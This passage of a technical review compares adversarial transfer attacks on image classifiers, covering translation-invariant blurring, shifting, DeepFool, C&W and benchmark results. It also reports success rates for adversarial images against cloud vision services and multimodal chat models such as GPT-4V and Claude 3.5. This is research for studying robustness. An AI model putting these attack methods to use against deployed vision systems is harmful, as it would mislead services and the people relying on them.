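Shifting raised the average over the four undefended targets from 54.3% to 72.6%. Part of that rise may come from computing five gradients per step instead of one. But Zhao and colleagues used five copies for each of the five input transformations, and shifting still beat scaling and Admix on every undefended target. It did about as well as variance tuning and slightly worse than input diversity.

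The results on DiffPure are the reverse of those in the 2026 benchmark. On DiffPure, shifting added only 3.0 points to PGD's success rate, while the blur added 19.0 points to MI-FGSM's. Real shifts therefore help mainly on undefended models, and the blur helps mainly on certain defences. The two benchmarks differ in many other ways, including the classifier behind DiffPure, but this pattern is expected if the blur works by removing fine detail and real shifting does not.

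Zhao and colleagues explain their ranking by input diversity in a general sense, which they measure as the average change that a transformation makes to the score of the top label. The change was 0.23 for resizing and padding, 0.0017 for shifting, and smaller still for scaling and noise. This roughly matches the order of transfer, but shifting transferred almost as well as resizing and padding despite changing the score less than a hundredth as much. An average can also hide changes that cancel between images. A more natural explanation is that small shifts leave the scores nearly unchanged but alter the gradient considerably, which would be consistent with the argument about exact invariance.

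Zhao and colleagues also measured how visible the perturbations were, using peak signal-to-noise ratio, which falls as the average squared change to the image grows. The ratio was 28.1 decibels for PGD, 27.9 for shifting and 24.9 for MI-FGSM, so momentum's perturbations were roughly 45% larger in L2 norm than PGD's under the same L-infinity budget. The larger size may explain part of momentum's advantage. It can't explain much of the advantage of shifting, because shifting's perturbations were almost the same size as PGD's.

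TA-Bench offers less direct evidence. Li and colleagues chose shifting over blurring because shifting had outperformed a 7 by 7 Gaussian kernel in several earlier implementations. That result is not evidence of how a 15 by 15 kernel performs on defended models.

They then searched through combinations of transformations and optimisers, measuring the target models' average accuracy, where lower figures mean a stronger attack. I-FGSM left accuracy at 91.6% and MI-FGSM at 87.6%. The best combination reduced it to 42.4% by adding random noise, dropping patches of the perturbation, resizing and padding the image, shifting it, and using look-ahead momentum. The ten strongest combinations all included shifting, but they also all included the noise, dropped patches and resizing, so they don't show how much shifting contributed.

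The list of the ten weakest combinations is more useful. It includes the plain attacks and MI-FGSM, but not shifting alone. If the search covered shifting alone, as a full grid search would, shifting must have done at least slightly better than MI-FGSM under this protocol.

In *BlackboxBench*, Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) ran 30 transfer attacks from five ImageNet surrogates against 14 undefended and three adversarially trained models. The strongest untargeted attack was SIA, which applies different transformations to different blocks of the image. Like Zhao and colleagues, they found that input diversity still beats some later methods. The *BlackboxBench* overview does not discuss the translation-invariant attack separately. Most of the 98 pairs of attacks they tested were stronger than either attack in the pair, which is another reason not to judge the blur only by how it performs alone.

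### Results by architecture

*Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* tested only convolutional networks. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability* (2023) explains that these networks share some biases, so transfer among them overstates transfer in general. When it retested 12 attacks on 18 models of four types, the ranking of the attacks changed, and no adversarial example fooled every model.

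The effect of the blur varies among transformers. In Wang and colleagues' results, TIM did worse than MI-FGSM on PiT, Visformer and Swin but about equally well on ViT. This fits two results described earlier, in which blurring helped the SID attack on ViT-B but did harm on Swin-B in Jiang and Chen's test. Patch size is one possible reason. The standard ViT divides an image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and Swin into patches of 4 by 4, so Swin may be more sensitive to the fine detail that the blur removes. None of these experiments tested this by varying only the patch size.

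In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, actually shifting the images raised PGD's success rate against ViT from 21.2% to 34.5%. The blur's failure to help on most transformers is therefore probably due more to smoothing than to how transformers respond to shifted images.

Transformers can also serve as surrogates. Li and colleagues made adversarial examples on each of their ten models and tested them on the other nine. The best combination of attacks, which includes shifting, left the targets with the following average accuracy, in percent.

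| Surrogate | I-FGSM | Best combination |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 90.3 | 32.7 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 88.3 | 33.6 |
| BEiT-B | 89.6 | 33.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 87.8 | 35.7 |
| DeiT-B | 90.3 | 36.6 |
| Swin-B | 94.8 | 45.2 |
| Mixer-B | 94.4 | 46.6 |
| VGG-19 | 91.2 | 48.3 |
| EfficientNetV2-M | 95.5 | 53.0 |
| Inception v3 | 93.7 | 58.6 |

ViT-B, DeiT-B and BEiT-B share an architecture and differ only in how they were trained, yet their results with the combination range from 32.7% to 36.6%. Inception v3, the usual surrogate in the older literature, was the worst of the ten, so conclusions about which attack is best may rest on an unusually poor surrogate.

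These figures show that attacks with shifting work well on transformers, but they don't isolate the effect of shifting, and none of the attacks blurs the gradient. Blurring could affect a transformer's gradient differently from a ResNet's. A transformer cuts the image along a fixed grid, so part of its gradient may stay fixed to that grid when the picture moves, as the 2019 approximation requires. If this part is large, the approximation may be more accurate for transformers than for the convolutional networks it was designed for.

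Strong adversarial training makes a larger difference than architecture. Zhao and colleagues included a model trained on multi-step L-infinity attacks, which mislabels 22.2% of their clean images. Its error rate was 22.1% under PGD, 22.6% under MI-FGSM and 22.9% under the shifted attack, so the attacks had almost no effect. A model trained against L2 perturbations had much higher error rates, 61.2% under PGD and 62.3% under the shifted attack, but shifting again added almost nothing.

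Li and colleagues found the same with three more recent adversarially trained models at a budget of 8. Averaged over the ten surrogates, the models classified 96.3% of the I-FGSM images correctly and 94.7% of the images from the best combination. The same combination more than halved the accuracy of undefended models. Replacing the ordinary ResNet-50 surrogate with an adversarially trained one helped the attack more against the adversarially trained models, reducing their accuracy from 94.2% to 86.4%. Zheng and colleagues likewise found that adversarial examples transfer better between models with the same kind of training, which they attribute to the models' reliance on similar frequencies.

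### Targeted transfer

Wang and colleagues tested targeted attacks separately. They again used ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a budget of 16, but ran the attacks for 300 steps. They did not include TIM in these tests, so the results show only how hard targeted attacks are and which defences resist them. The table gives success rates in percent for four input transformations and for the logit attack, which raises the score of the chosen label directly.

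| Attack | VGG-16 | Swin | HGD | NRP | DiffPure | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 22.8 | 10.5 | 32.6 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| BSR | 27.2 | 29.2 | 17.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Everywhere | 64.2 | 54.7 | 56.3 | 2.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| L2T | 80.5 | 84.3 | 86.8 | 2.7 | 2.9 | 0.2 |
| OPS | 19.7 | 24.8 | 70.0 | 48.8 | 39.1 | 45.2 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that attacks designed for targeted transfer generally do better than attacks designed for untargeted transfer. However, the highest average in their table belongs to L2T, an untargeted attack that learns which combination of transformations to apply at each step. Everywhere, which attacks many small regions of the image at once, has the highest average among the attacks designed for targeted transfer.

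Most attacks here fool HGD about as often as they fool undefended networks, but they almost never fool the other defences. OPS is the exception and succeeds more often against the defences than against VGG-16 or Swin.

Zhao and colleagues found that momentum alone was not enough for targeted transfer. MI-FGSM and a related attack never exceeded 3%, however many steps they took, while a version that looks ahead using only the previous gradient reached 9.4%. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the fact that a targeted perturbation must represent the chosen class, whereas an untargeted attack can succeed by pushing the image in many directions.

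The best evidence that the blur helps targeted attacks is still the 2018 competition entry by Sharma, Le and Alzantot, in which MI-FGSM almost never succeeded without it. Most of their surrogates were adversarially trained, and this may matter as much as the blur. The targeted attacks in the 2026 benchmark used an ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate instead, and they mostly failed against every defence except the denoiser. A direct test would run the logit attack from both kinds of surrogate at a budget of 16, with no blur, a small kernel and a 15 by 15 kernel.

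## Comparison with DeepFool and other minimal-perturbation attacks

The benchmarks above fix the perturbation budget and count how many images fool each target. Minimal-perturbation attacks such as DeepFool instead look for the smallest change that alters a model's answer, so their result is a distance for each image. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, set out the two problems side by side. In terms of the loss J and the predicted label k, they are

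$$\text{fixed budget:}\;\; \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \epsilon} J(x+\delta, y) \qquad\qquad \text{minimal:}\;\; \min_{\delta} \lVert \delta \rVert \;\text{ such that }\; k(x+\delta) \neq k(x)$$

When the attacker has full access to a model, solving either the minimal-perturbation problem or the fixed-budget problem largely solves the other. If the smallest successful change to an image has size d, any budget of at least d is enough, so a list of these distances gives the success rate at every budget. This does not hold for transfer attacks, because the attacker cannot infer where the target's boundary lies from the distance to the surrogate's boundary. An image that only just crosses the surrogate's boundary may not cross the target's.

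### How DeepFool works

Take a classifier with two labels and a score f(x) that is positive for one label and negative for the other. The decision boundary is the set of images with a score of zero. If f is linear, f(x) = w·x + b, the boundary is flat and the shortest way to it runs along w. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, start from this case, where the smallest perturbation is exactly

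$$r = -\frac{f(x)}{\lVert w \rVert_2^2}\, w, \qquad \lVert r \rVert_2 = \frac{|f(x)|}{\lVert w \rVert_2}$$

A neural network is not linear, so DeepFool replaces it with its linear approximation at the current image, takes the exact step for that approximation, and repeats the process from the new image until the label changes:

$$x_{i+1} = x_i - \frac{f(x_i)}{\lVert \nabla f(x_i) \rVert_2^2}\, \nabla f(x_i)$$

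When the input is a single number, this is Newton's method for finding where a function equals zero. For example, if f(x) = x² − 1 and x starts at 2, the first three steps lead to 1.25, 1.025 and 1.0003. The steps approach the boundary at 1 but never cross it, so the label would never change. DeepFool therefore multiplies the total perturbation by 1.02. In this example, the change grows from −0.9997 to −1.0197, which moves x to 0.980, just across the boundary.

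With more than two labels, there is a boundary between the current label y and each rival label k. DeepFool estimates the distance to each one from the gap between the two scores and the gradient of that gap, then steps towards the nearest:

$$\hat{l} = \arg\min_{k \neq y} \frac{|f_k(x_i) - f_y(x_i)|}{\lVert \nabla f_k(x_i) - \nabla f_y(x_i) \rVert_2}$$

At every step, DeepFool moves toward the label whose boundary it estimates to be nearest, which may not be the label with the second-highest score. If the second-highest label trails by 1 and the gradient of the gap has length 2, its boundary is about 0.5 away. If another label trails by 2 but the gradient of its gap has length 10, its boundary is only about 0.2 away. The procedure is greedy and may miss the true minimum. In the original tests, it usually needed fewer than three steps.

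Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also give a version for the L-infinity norm. Writing f′ for the score gap to the nearest rival and w′ for its gradient, the step is

$$r_i = \frac{|f'|}{\lVert w' \rVert_1}\, \mathrm{sign}(w')$$

In its L∞ version, DeepFool's step follows the sign of a gradient, as FGSM's does, but its size depends on the image. The two steps have the same direction when there are only two labels, but their directions can differ when there are more. The gradient of cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is the sum of p_k(∇f_k − ∇f_y) over all rival labels k, where y is the true label and f_k and p_k are the logit and probability that the network gives to label k. FGSM therefore pushes towards all the rivals, in proportion to their probabilities, while DeepFool pushes only towards the nearest.

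### The original comparison with FGSM

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues divided the L2 norm of each perturbation by the L2 norm of the image and averaged the results. For FGSM, they used the smallest budget that caused 90% of the images to be misclassified.

| Network and data set | DeepFool | FGSM | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.20 | 1.0 | 5 |
| Fully connected network, MNIST | 0.11 | 0.39 | 4 |
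| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.023 | 0.12 | 5 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.030 | 0.13 | 4 |
| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 0.0027 | 0.035 | 13 |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.0019 | 0.047 | 25 |

The comparison favours DeepFool in two ways. FGSM used one perturbation budget for all images, set by the harder ones, so it changed most images more than necessary. FGSM is also an L-infinity attack, but the table gives perturbation sizes in L2. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared FGSM with the L-infinity version of DeepFool by the largest change to a pixel, FGSM's perturbations were only 1.9 to 3 times as large on the four smaller networks.

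DeepFool's perturbations are also much smaller than those typical of transfer research. For an image whose pixel values have a root mean square of 128, an FGSM perturbation with the usual budget of 16 has a relative size of 0.125, about 66 times DeepFool's average on GoogLeNet. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues designed DeepFool to measure how robust a network is, and a larger perturbation would give a worse estimate.

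### Attacks that find smaller perturbations

The attack of Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, usually called C&W, gives up DeepFool's geometric steps for general-purpose optimisation. In its untargeted form, it minimises

$$\lVert \delta \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \cdot \max\Big( f_y(x+\delta) - \max_{k \neq y} f_k(x+\delta),\; -\kappa \Big)$$

The first term keeps the perturbation small, and the second falls as another label's score rises relative to the true label's. The attack searches for a weight λ that balances them. The confidence setting κ determines when the second term stops falling. With κ = 0, it stops falling once the two scores are equal, so the attack ends near the decision boundary. With κ = 30, the attack continues until the other label's score is 30 higher than the true label's, which requires a larger perturbation.

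C&W needs a great deal of computation, and several later attacks were designed to match it with less. DDN (decoupled direction and norm) sets the perturbation's length separately from its direction, shortening the perturbation after a success and lengthening it after a failure. FMN (fast minimum-norm) extends this idea to other norms. FAB (fast adaptive boundary) builds on DeepFool's linear approximation but is designed to stay close to the original image as it moves towards the boundary.

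*SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023) identifies two reasons why DeepFool doesn't find the smallest perturbation. First, it often overshoots the decision boundary. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, its perturbations could be shrunk by almost a tenth before the success rate dropped sharply. Second, its perturbations often point in the wrong direction. The shortest path to the boundary meets it at a right angle, so the cosine between the perturbation and the gradient at the boundary should be 1. DeepFool's average was 0.89 on a small LeNet but 0.14 on the ResNet-18.

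SuperDeepFool corrects the direction of the perturbation. It runs DeepFool until the label changes, computes the gradient w of the score gap at that point, and projects the perturbation onto w. It then repeats these steps from the new point. This raised the cosine on the ResNet-18 to 0.72. The table shows median L2 perturbations on ImageNet for two ResNet-50 networks, and the average number of gradients per image for the undefended one.

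| Attack | Undefended | Adversarially trained | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.31 | 1.36 | 23 |
| C&W | 0.21 | 1.17 | 82,667 |
| DDN | 0.17 | 1.10 | 1,000 |
| FAB | 0.10 | 0.81 | 900 |
| FMN | 0.10 | 0.82 | 1,000 |
| SuperDeepFool | 0.09 | 0.80 | 37 |

FAB and FMN come within about 0.02 of SuperDeepFool on both networks, so its clearest advantage is speed.

Cinà and colleagues warn that new attacks tend to beat earlier ones in the papers that introduce them, but that settings differ between papers. AttackBench runs 102 implementations of about 20 attacks, with at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. For each image, it uses the smallest perturbation found by any attack as the best known answer. An attack that matches that answer on every image gets an optimality score of 100%.

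AttackBench, which does not include SuperDeepFool, ranks the other attacks differently from the table above. Under the L2 norm, DDN came first on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and FMN was in the top five on both. On CIFAR-10, DDN scored 92.9% and FMN 90.8%. DeepFool was among the worst, at 40.6% in one software library and 32.3% in another. Jérôme Rony, the second author of *AttackBench*, was also the first author of DDN, though the score depends little on judgement.

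The L-infinity results on CIFAR-10 are more surprising, with I-FGSM scoring 94.6%, FGSM 62.9% and DeepFool 46.8%. FGSM therefore found smaller perturbations than DeepFool overall. This reverses the 2015 result, probably in part because AttackBench searches for the smallest successful FGSM budget for each image. The models also differ, since four of the five have defences. With such a search, a fixed-budget attack can measure distances very well. DeepFool's perturbations are therefore smaller than those in transfer studies mainly because it stops at the boundary, which any gradient attack could do.

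### Two models with slightly different boundaries

A small example shows why stopping there hurts transfer. Suppose an image has two pixels and both models are linear, where a negative score means the model is fooled. The surrogate's score is 1, with gradient (3, 4). The target's score is 1.2, with gradient (4, 3).

The surrogate's gradient has a squared length of 25, so DeepFool moves the image by −(3, 4)/25 = (−0.12, −0.16). This lowers the surrogate's score by 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, to 0. It lowers the target's score by 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, to 0.24. The table compares this perturbation with others.

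| Perturbation | L2 length | Surrogate's score | Target's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.20 | 0 | 0.24 |
| DeepFool with 2% overshoot | 0.204 | −0.02 | 0.22 |
| Sign step of 0.5 per pixel | 0.71 | −2.5 | −2.3 |
| DeepFool's direction, stretched to length 0.71 | 0.71 | −2.54 | −2.19 |
| Sign step, shrunk to length 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.21 |

DeepFool's perturbation with overshoot fools the surrogate but not the target. The sign step of 0.5 fools both models, and so does a step of the same length in DeepFool's direction. When the sign step is shortened to DeepFool's length, it fools neither. The difference between the two attacks in this example therefore comes from the size of the perturbation, not its direction.

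The stretched DeepFool perturbation changes one pixel by 0.57, more than the sign step's 0.5. Scaling it back to (−0.375, −0.5) keeps it within the same L-infinity limit and still leaves the target's score at −1.8. Fooling the target requires a length of just over 0.25 in DeepFool's direction and 0.242 in the sign direction, a difference of only about 3%.

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived the general rule behind this arithmetic. For a linear approximation and an L2 budget of ε, an attack along the surrogate's gradient ĝ raises the loss of a target with gradient g by

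$$\Delta J = \epsilon \cdot \lVert g \rVert_2 \cdot R, \qquad R = \frac{\hat g \cdot g}{\lVert \hat g \rVert_2 \lVert g \rVert_2}$$

The alignment R is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. The same formula gives how much a score falls. In the example, R = 24/25 = 0.96, and DeepFool lowers the target's score by 0.20 × 5 × 0.96 = 0.96.

An attacker can improve transfer by enlarging the perturbation or by bringing its direction closer to the target model's gradient. FGSM and TI-FGSM perturbations are about the same size, so any benefit from the blur must come mainly from direction. Comparing FGSM with DeepFool mostly tests the effect of size.

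Demontis and colleagues tested how gradient alignment affects transfer on images of the digits 8 and 9, with surrogates and targets trained on different examples. Pairs with better-aligned gradients had higher transfer error relative to a direct attack on the target. Strongly regularised surrogates, which learn smoother functions, usually gave better transfer at the same perturbation budget. An attacker has to change an image more to fool such a surrogate. A minimal-perturbation attack on a smooth surrogate should therefore transfer better, both because the gradients are better aligned and because the perturbation is larger.

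They argue that attacks which maximise the loss within a perturbation budget transfer better than minimum-distance attacks, because the resulting images lie deeper inside the wrong class. They support this with earlier studies and a diagram, but their own experiments use only loss-maximising attacks, so they do not compare the two.

### Transfer experiments with DeepFool and C&W

Ravikumar, Kodge and colleagues (2020), in *TREND*, compared the two kinds of attack. They trained ten copies of each network from random starting weights, made adversarial examples on one copy (the surrogate) and tried them on the other nine (the targets). They kept only images that both the surrogate and the target classified correctly, and defined the transfer rate as the share of adversarial examples that fooled the target among those that fooled the surrogate. PGD took 40 steps with a budget of 8/255. The table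 gives results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, trained with SGD and with Adam. Perturbation sizes are on a 0 to 1 pixel scale.

| Attack | Transfer, SGD (%) | L2 | L-infinity | Transfer, Adam (%) | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 89.9 | 1.409 | 0.031 | 98.2 | 1.430 | 0.031 |
| DeepFool | 5.5 | 0.413 | 0.008 | 3.7 | 0.283 | 0.006 |
| C&W, κ = 0 | 3.9 | 0.178 | 0.019 | 3.1 | 0.141 | 0.018 |
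| C&W, κ = 30 | 82.9 | 0.991 | 0.086 | 25.1 | 0.265 | 0.033 |

The pattern held for the other networks and for CIFAR-100. Across all twelve combinations of network, optimiser and data set, DeepFool's transfer rate ranged from 1.5% to 15.8%, and PGD's from 49% to 98%. DeepFool mostly failed to transfer even though the surrogate and target shared an architecture and a training set, which makes transfer easy.

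The attacks were not matched for perturbation size. On the SGD-trained ResNet-18, DeepFool's perturbations were less than a third as large as PGD's in L2 norm and about a quarter as large in L-infinity norm. Size seems to have been the main difference, because DeepFool's perturbations were probably sign patterns like PGD's. Their average L2 norm was 0.413, and changing all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by 0.008, DeepFool's L-infinity norm, would give 0.443. DeepFool must therefore have changed nearly all the values by nearly the same amount, as its L-infinity version does.

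The confidence setting, κ, provides a better test because it changes only how far C&W pushes an image past the decision boundary. Raising κ from 0 to 30 increased transfer between the SGD-trained networks from 3.9% to 82.9%, but made the perturbation's L2 norm more than five times as large. On VGG11 with batch normalisation, also with SGD and CIFAR-10, C&W with κ = 30 transferred better than PGD (86.8% compared with 83.0%). Its L2 norm was smaller than PGD's (1.044 compared with 1.508), but its largest pixel change was more than three times as large. Minimal-perturbation attacks can transfer well when they are set to go past the boundary, but their perturbations are then no longer minimal.

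L2 norm alone does not determine transfer. In the Adam columns, DeepFool and C&W with κ = 30 had similar L2 norms, 0.283 and 0.265, but C&W transferred almost seven times as often, probably because it used its changes more efficiently. A sign pattern changes unimportant pixels as much as important ones, and DeepFool stopped near the boundary by design, while C&W raised the rival label's score well above the original label's. Transfer may depend more on how far an image lies beyond the surrogate's boundary than on its distance from the original image.

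Ravikumar and colleagues advise against using DeepFool for transfer attacks. They note that giving it a confidence setting would defeat its purpose of finding the smallest perturbation.

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, ran a larger experiment on ImageNet, testing transfer between all 306 ordered pairs of 18 undefended networks. They tested C&W and EAD, a C&W variant that also penalises the sum of absolute pixel changes, but not DeepFool. For untargeted attacks, FGSM transferred best, followed by I-FGSM, EAD and C&W. Raising κ improved transfer for C&W and EAD, but both still transferred far less well than I-FGSM.

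Perturbation size also explains at least part of this ranking. Su and colleagues ran I-FGSM with budgets of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on a 0 to 1 pixel scale, and transfer rose with the budget. The largest budget is nearly five times the usual 16/255, while C&W and EAD kept their perturbations as small as κ allowed. Su and colleagues also divided successes by all attempted images, including those that failed on the surrogate. This lowers the measured transfer rate at high confidence, because C&W fails more often on the surrogate as κ rises.

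They also found that κ values aren't comparable across networks, because some networks produce a much wider range of scores than others. This may explain the difference between SGD and Adam in Ravikumar and colleagues' results. On the Adam-trained ResNet-18, a lead of 30 required a perturbation only about a quarter as large as on the SGD-trained one, and transfer was correspondingly lower. An attacker who wants a given chance of transfer therefore can't use the same κ for every surrogate.

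### Direct comparisons with TI-FGSM

TI-FGSM and DeepFool rarely appear in the same transfer experiment. *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (2023) includes both in its study of how transfer depends on what the attacker knows about the target. It uses the Torchattacks implementations and controls attack strength through the budget ε for TI-FGSM and the overshoot for DeepFool.

Setting TIFGSM's budget and DeepFool's overshoot does not make their perturbations the same size. The budget sets the same limit for every image, whereas the overshoot scales each perturbation in proportion to that image's distance from the decision boundary. For example, doubling DeepFool perturbations of 0.1 and 1 gives 0.2 and 2. Unless the experimenter also equalises the sizes, a higher success rate for TIFGSM is not evidence that blurring helps, since plain FGSM at the same budget would probably beat DeepFool too. The Torchattacks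 function also applies input diversity by default, which makes the effect of the blur even harder to isolate.

Scaling each DeepFool perturbation to the norm of the corresponding TI-FGSM perturbation would remove the difference in size, but plain FGSM would still be a better baseline for measuring the effect of the blur. Even with equal norms, the images would not look equally altered, because smooth perturbations are easier to see. The norm of a scaled DeepFool perturbation would also no longer measure the distance to the decision boundary, which DeepFool is designed to estimate.

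### Universal perturbations

DeepFool's steps can nevertheless produce perturbations that transfer. In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2016), Moosavi-Dezfooli and three co-authors looked for a single perturbation v that fools a network on most images. Their algorithm goes through a set of training images one by one. If v already changes the network's answer for an image, the algorithm moves on. If not, it uses DeepFool to find the smallest extra change Δv that takes the image, with v already added, across the boundary. It then updates the shared perturbation:

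$$v \leftarrow \Pi_{\epsilon}(v + \Delta v)$$

The projection Π keeps v within a fixed size limit. The algorithm passes through the images repeatedly until v fools the network on a large enough share of them. The resulting v also fools the network on new images and, to a considerable extent, fools networks with other architectures.

A perturbation built from DeepFool steps can therefore work on more than one model. The universal version differs from ordinary DeepFool in its stopping rule. Ordinary DeepFool stops as soon as one image crosses one boundary, but the universal version keeps adding steps up to a fixed budget, and the resulting perturbation pushes many images well past the boundary.

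Universal perturbations also differ from ordinary DeepFool perturbations in direction. They combine DeepFool steps from many images, and a step that suits only one image tends to be of little use on the next, so the process favours directions that the images share. Different networks may share these directions too. Scaling up an ordinary DeepFool perturbation to the same budget would match the size without selecting for shared directions. Universal perturbations therefore show that DeepFool's steps can contribute to transfer, but not how much of their success comes from size and how much from direction.

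## Transfer tests on commercial and multimodal systems

Researchers could download and inspect the target models discussed so far. With a commercial service, they can only send an image and read the reply. They don't know the model's architecture or training data, or how the service resizes and compresses the image first, so laboratory rankings may not hold. Researchers have hardly tested the translation-invariant attack on such systems, and none of the studies below compared an attack with and without the blur while keeping everything else the same.

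### Cloud image-recognition services

In *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022), Mao, Fu and colleagues sent adversarial images to Google Cloud Vision, AWS Rekognition, Alibaba's Aliyun and Baidu Cloud. They made 36,000 images from 200 photographs, using 180 combinations of surrogate, training method and attack.

Mao and colleagues tested nine attacks, including FGSM, DeepFool, C&W, a universal perturbation built from DeepFool steps, and PGD without the random start, which is I-FGSM. None used momentum, input diversity or the translation-invariant blur, so the results can't be used to rank TI-FGSM. The perturbation budget was large, at about 25 on the 0 to 255 scale instead of the usual 16, and they acknowledge that some of the noise was visible.

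Successes are harder to count on a commercial service than in the laboratory because a service returns several labels with confidence scores, drawn from a vocabulary much larger than ImageNet's. For one photograph of a baseball, AWS returned "Sports" at 91.7%, "Sphere" at 86.7% and "Baseball" at 78.9%. Mao and colleagues therefore listed by hand which of each service's labels fitted each of their ten ImageNet classes. They ignored labels with confidence below 50% on Google and AWS, or below 10% on Aliyun and Baidu. An image counted as misclassified if none of the remaining labels fitted its true class. By this rule, an attack that lowered "Baseball" from 79% to 49% on AWS would succeed if no other fitting label stayed above the threshold.

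The table gives misclassification rates in percent. The FGSM column is an estimate that adds about 7 points, FGSM's average lead in Mao and colleagues' regression, to each service's average. The rates are years old, and the services may have changed since.

| Service | Average of nine attacks | FGSM (estimated) | Random noise that fooled the surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud Vision | 23.2 | 30 | 39.1 |
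| Baidu Cloud | 19.3 | 26 | 36.7 |
| AWS Rekognition | 7.1 | 14 | 16.5 |
| Aliyun | 6.4 | 14 | 25.4 |

The attacks ranked in a familiar order. FGSM beat its iterative form by 7 points, which is consistent with Wang and colleagues' results on undefended laboratory models. DeepFool, which stops just past the surrogate's decision boundary, scored 12 points below FGSM and about the same as C&W.

DeepFool did better, roughly matching FGSM, when the measure was how often the service returned the surrogate's wrong label. DeepFool pushes an image toward a nearby class, whose label may share a broad term such as "sports" with the true label. A service might return that term for the unaltered photograph too, so such a match is weak evidence of transfer.

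Several laboratory findings about surrogates did not carry over. No architecture was consistently the best surrogate, although earlier work had favoured VGG networks. Simpler surrogates were not reliably better either. Three ResNets of different depths did about equally well, and VGG-16 beat both shallower and deeper VGG networks. These results don't directly contradict Demontis and colleagues, who studied the smoothness of the function a surrogate learns rather than its number of layers. Raising C&W's confidence setting κ often did not improve transfer, but the surrogate's margin predicted success fairly well when measured in probabilities rather than raw scores.

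The random-noise results in the last column are more awkward for transfer research. Mao and colleagues had found that misclassification rates correlated strongly with the perturbation's L2 norm (over 0.8) and much less with its L-infinity norm. To test this, they randomly moved every pixel value up or down by the full budget, trying up to 1,000 patterns per image until one fooled the surrogate. These perturbations used no gradients, yet they did better than the FGSM estimate on every service. The comparison somewhat favours the noise, because the noise results leave out images on which no pattern fooled the surrogate, and those were probably the harder ones. Even so, many of the errors in this study may come mostly from damage to the picture rather than from weaknesses that the surrogate and the service share.

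### Tests that included the blur

*Learning to Transform Dynamically for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2024) compares 13 attacks on the image services of Google and Microsoft Azure and on two early chatbots that accepted images, OpenAI's GPT-4V and Google's Bard. Unusually, it tests the translation-invariant attack without other input transformations. The surrogate was a group of four undefended networks. The table gives success rates in percent for five of the attacks. TIM is MI-FGSM with a Gaussian blur, and L2T is the paper's own method.

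| Attack | Google | Azure | GPT-4V | Bard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIM | 55.3 | 52.6 | 64.1 | 71.4 |
| Scale invariance | 77.5 | 69.8 | 62.4 | 79.7 |
| BSR | 74.4 | 55.8 | 82.5 | 95.1 |
| SIA | 77.5 | 69.1 | 89.6 | 94.2 |
| L2T | 86.5 | 82.7 | 96.7 | 99.9 |

TIM came 12th of 13 on both image services, tenth on GPT-4V and last on Bard, roughly as laboratory rankings on undefended models would predict. L2T was first on all four systems. The order of the methods between them varied by system. Scale invariance was second on Azure but 11th on GPT-4V, and BSR was second on Bard but tenth on Azure.

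The comparison on commercial systems leaves out MI-FGSM, so TIM's low rank doesn't show whether the blur helped. The laboratory results in the same paper are also inconclusive. Adding the blur to MI-FGSM lowered its average success over ten undefended models with nine of ten single surrogates, but raised it from 41.6% to 54.6% with the tenth, the transformer Swin. Swin was one of the four surrogates used in the commercial tests, so even the direction of the blur's effect there is hard to guess.

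The comparison also lacks a success rate for unaltered images. In a sample conversation, GPT-4V describes the unaltered photograph of a bee-eater as a kingfisher. A strict scorer would count the same answer on an attacked image as a success, even if the attack had no effect.

Other researchers have tested Google Cloud Vision on images from attacks that combine the translation-invariant method with momentum and further transformations. *Enhancing Targeted Attack Transferability via Diversified Weight Pruning* (2022) reports 27% targeted success on 100 images, counting a success when the service returned at least one label close in meaning to the target. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation* (2022) reports 232 successes in 500 targeted attempts, where the target could appear anywhere among ten labels. *StyLess* (2023) reports 75.6% success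 for an untargeted attack, which only had to change the service's top label.

All three papers used the combination as a baseline and improved on it with a new method. None removed the blur to measure its contribution. The three rates are not comparable with one another because the papers define success so differently.

The attack in *S$^4$ST* (2024) transforms the image mainly by rescaling it. With a single ResNet-50 as the surrogate, its targeted success rate averaged 69.6% across Google, Azure and Baidu. Unaltered images sent to Baidu as a check never produced the target label, so the successes there must come from the perturbations. *Everywhere Attack* (2025), by contrast, describes Google's service as much harder to fool than the usual laboratory models. The two papers used different attacks and surrogates, so both descriptions may be accurate.

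### Multimodal language models

Recent work has mostly moved to multimodal language models, which take images and text as input and output text. Liang, Cao and Xiao (2026) ran the most relevant test of the blur in *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples*. Their attack, PIA, randomly distorts the image's perspective, as if the camera had moved, and averages the gradients over 20 distorted copies. They made adversarial examples from 100 photographs on a ResNet-50, with a budget of 16, and tested them on Qwen2-VL, Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o, all from 2024.

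For the yes/no question, they asked whether the image was a photo of its true label and counted "No" as a success. For the open question, they asked for the main object in the image, and Claude 3.5 judged whether the answer matched the true label.

Liang and colleagues ran five attacks, first without input diversity and the blur, then with both. The percentages below are averages calculated from their results for the five attacks.

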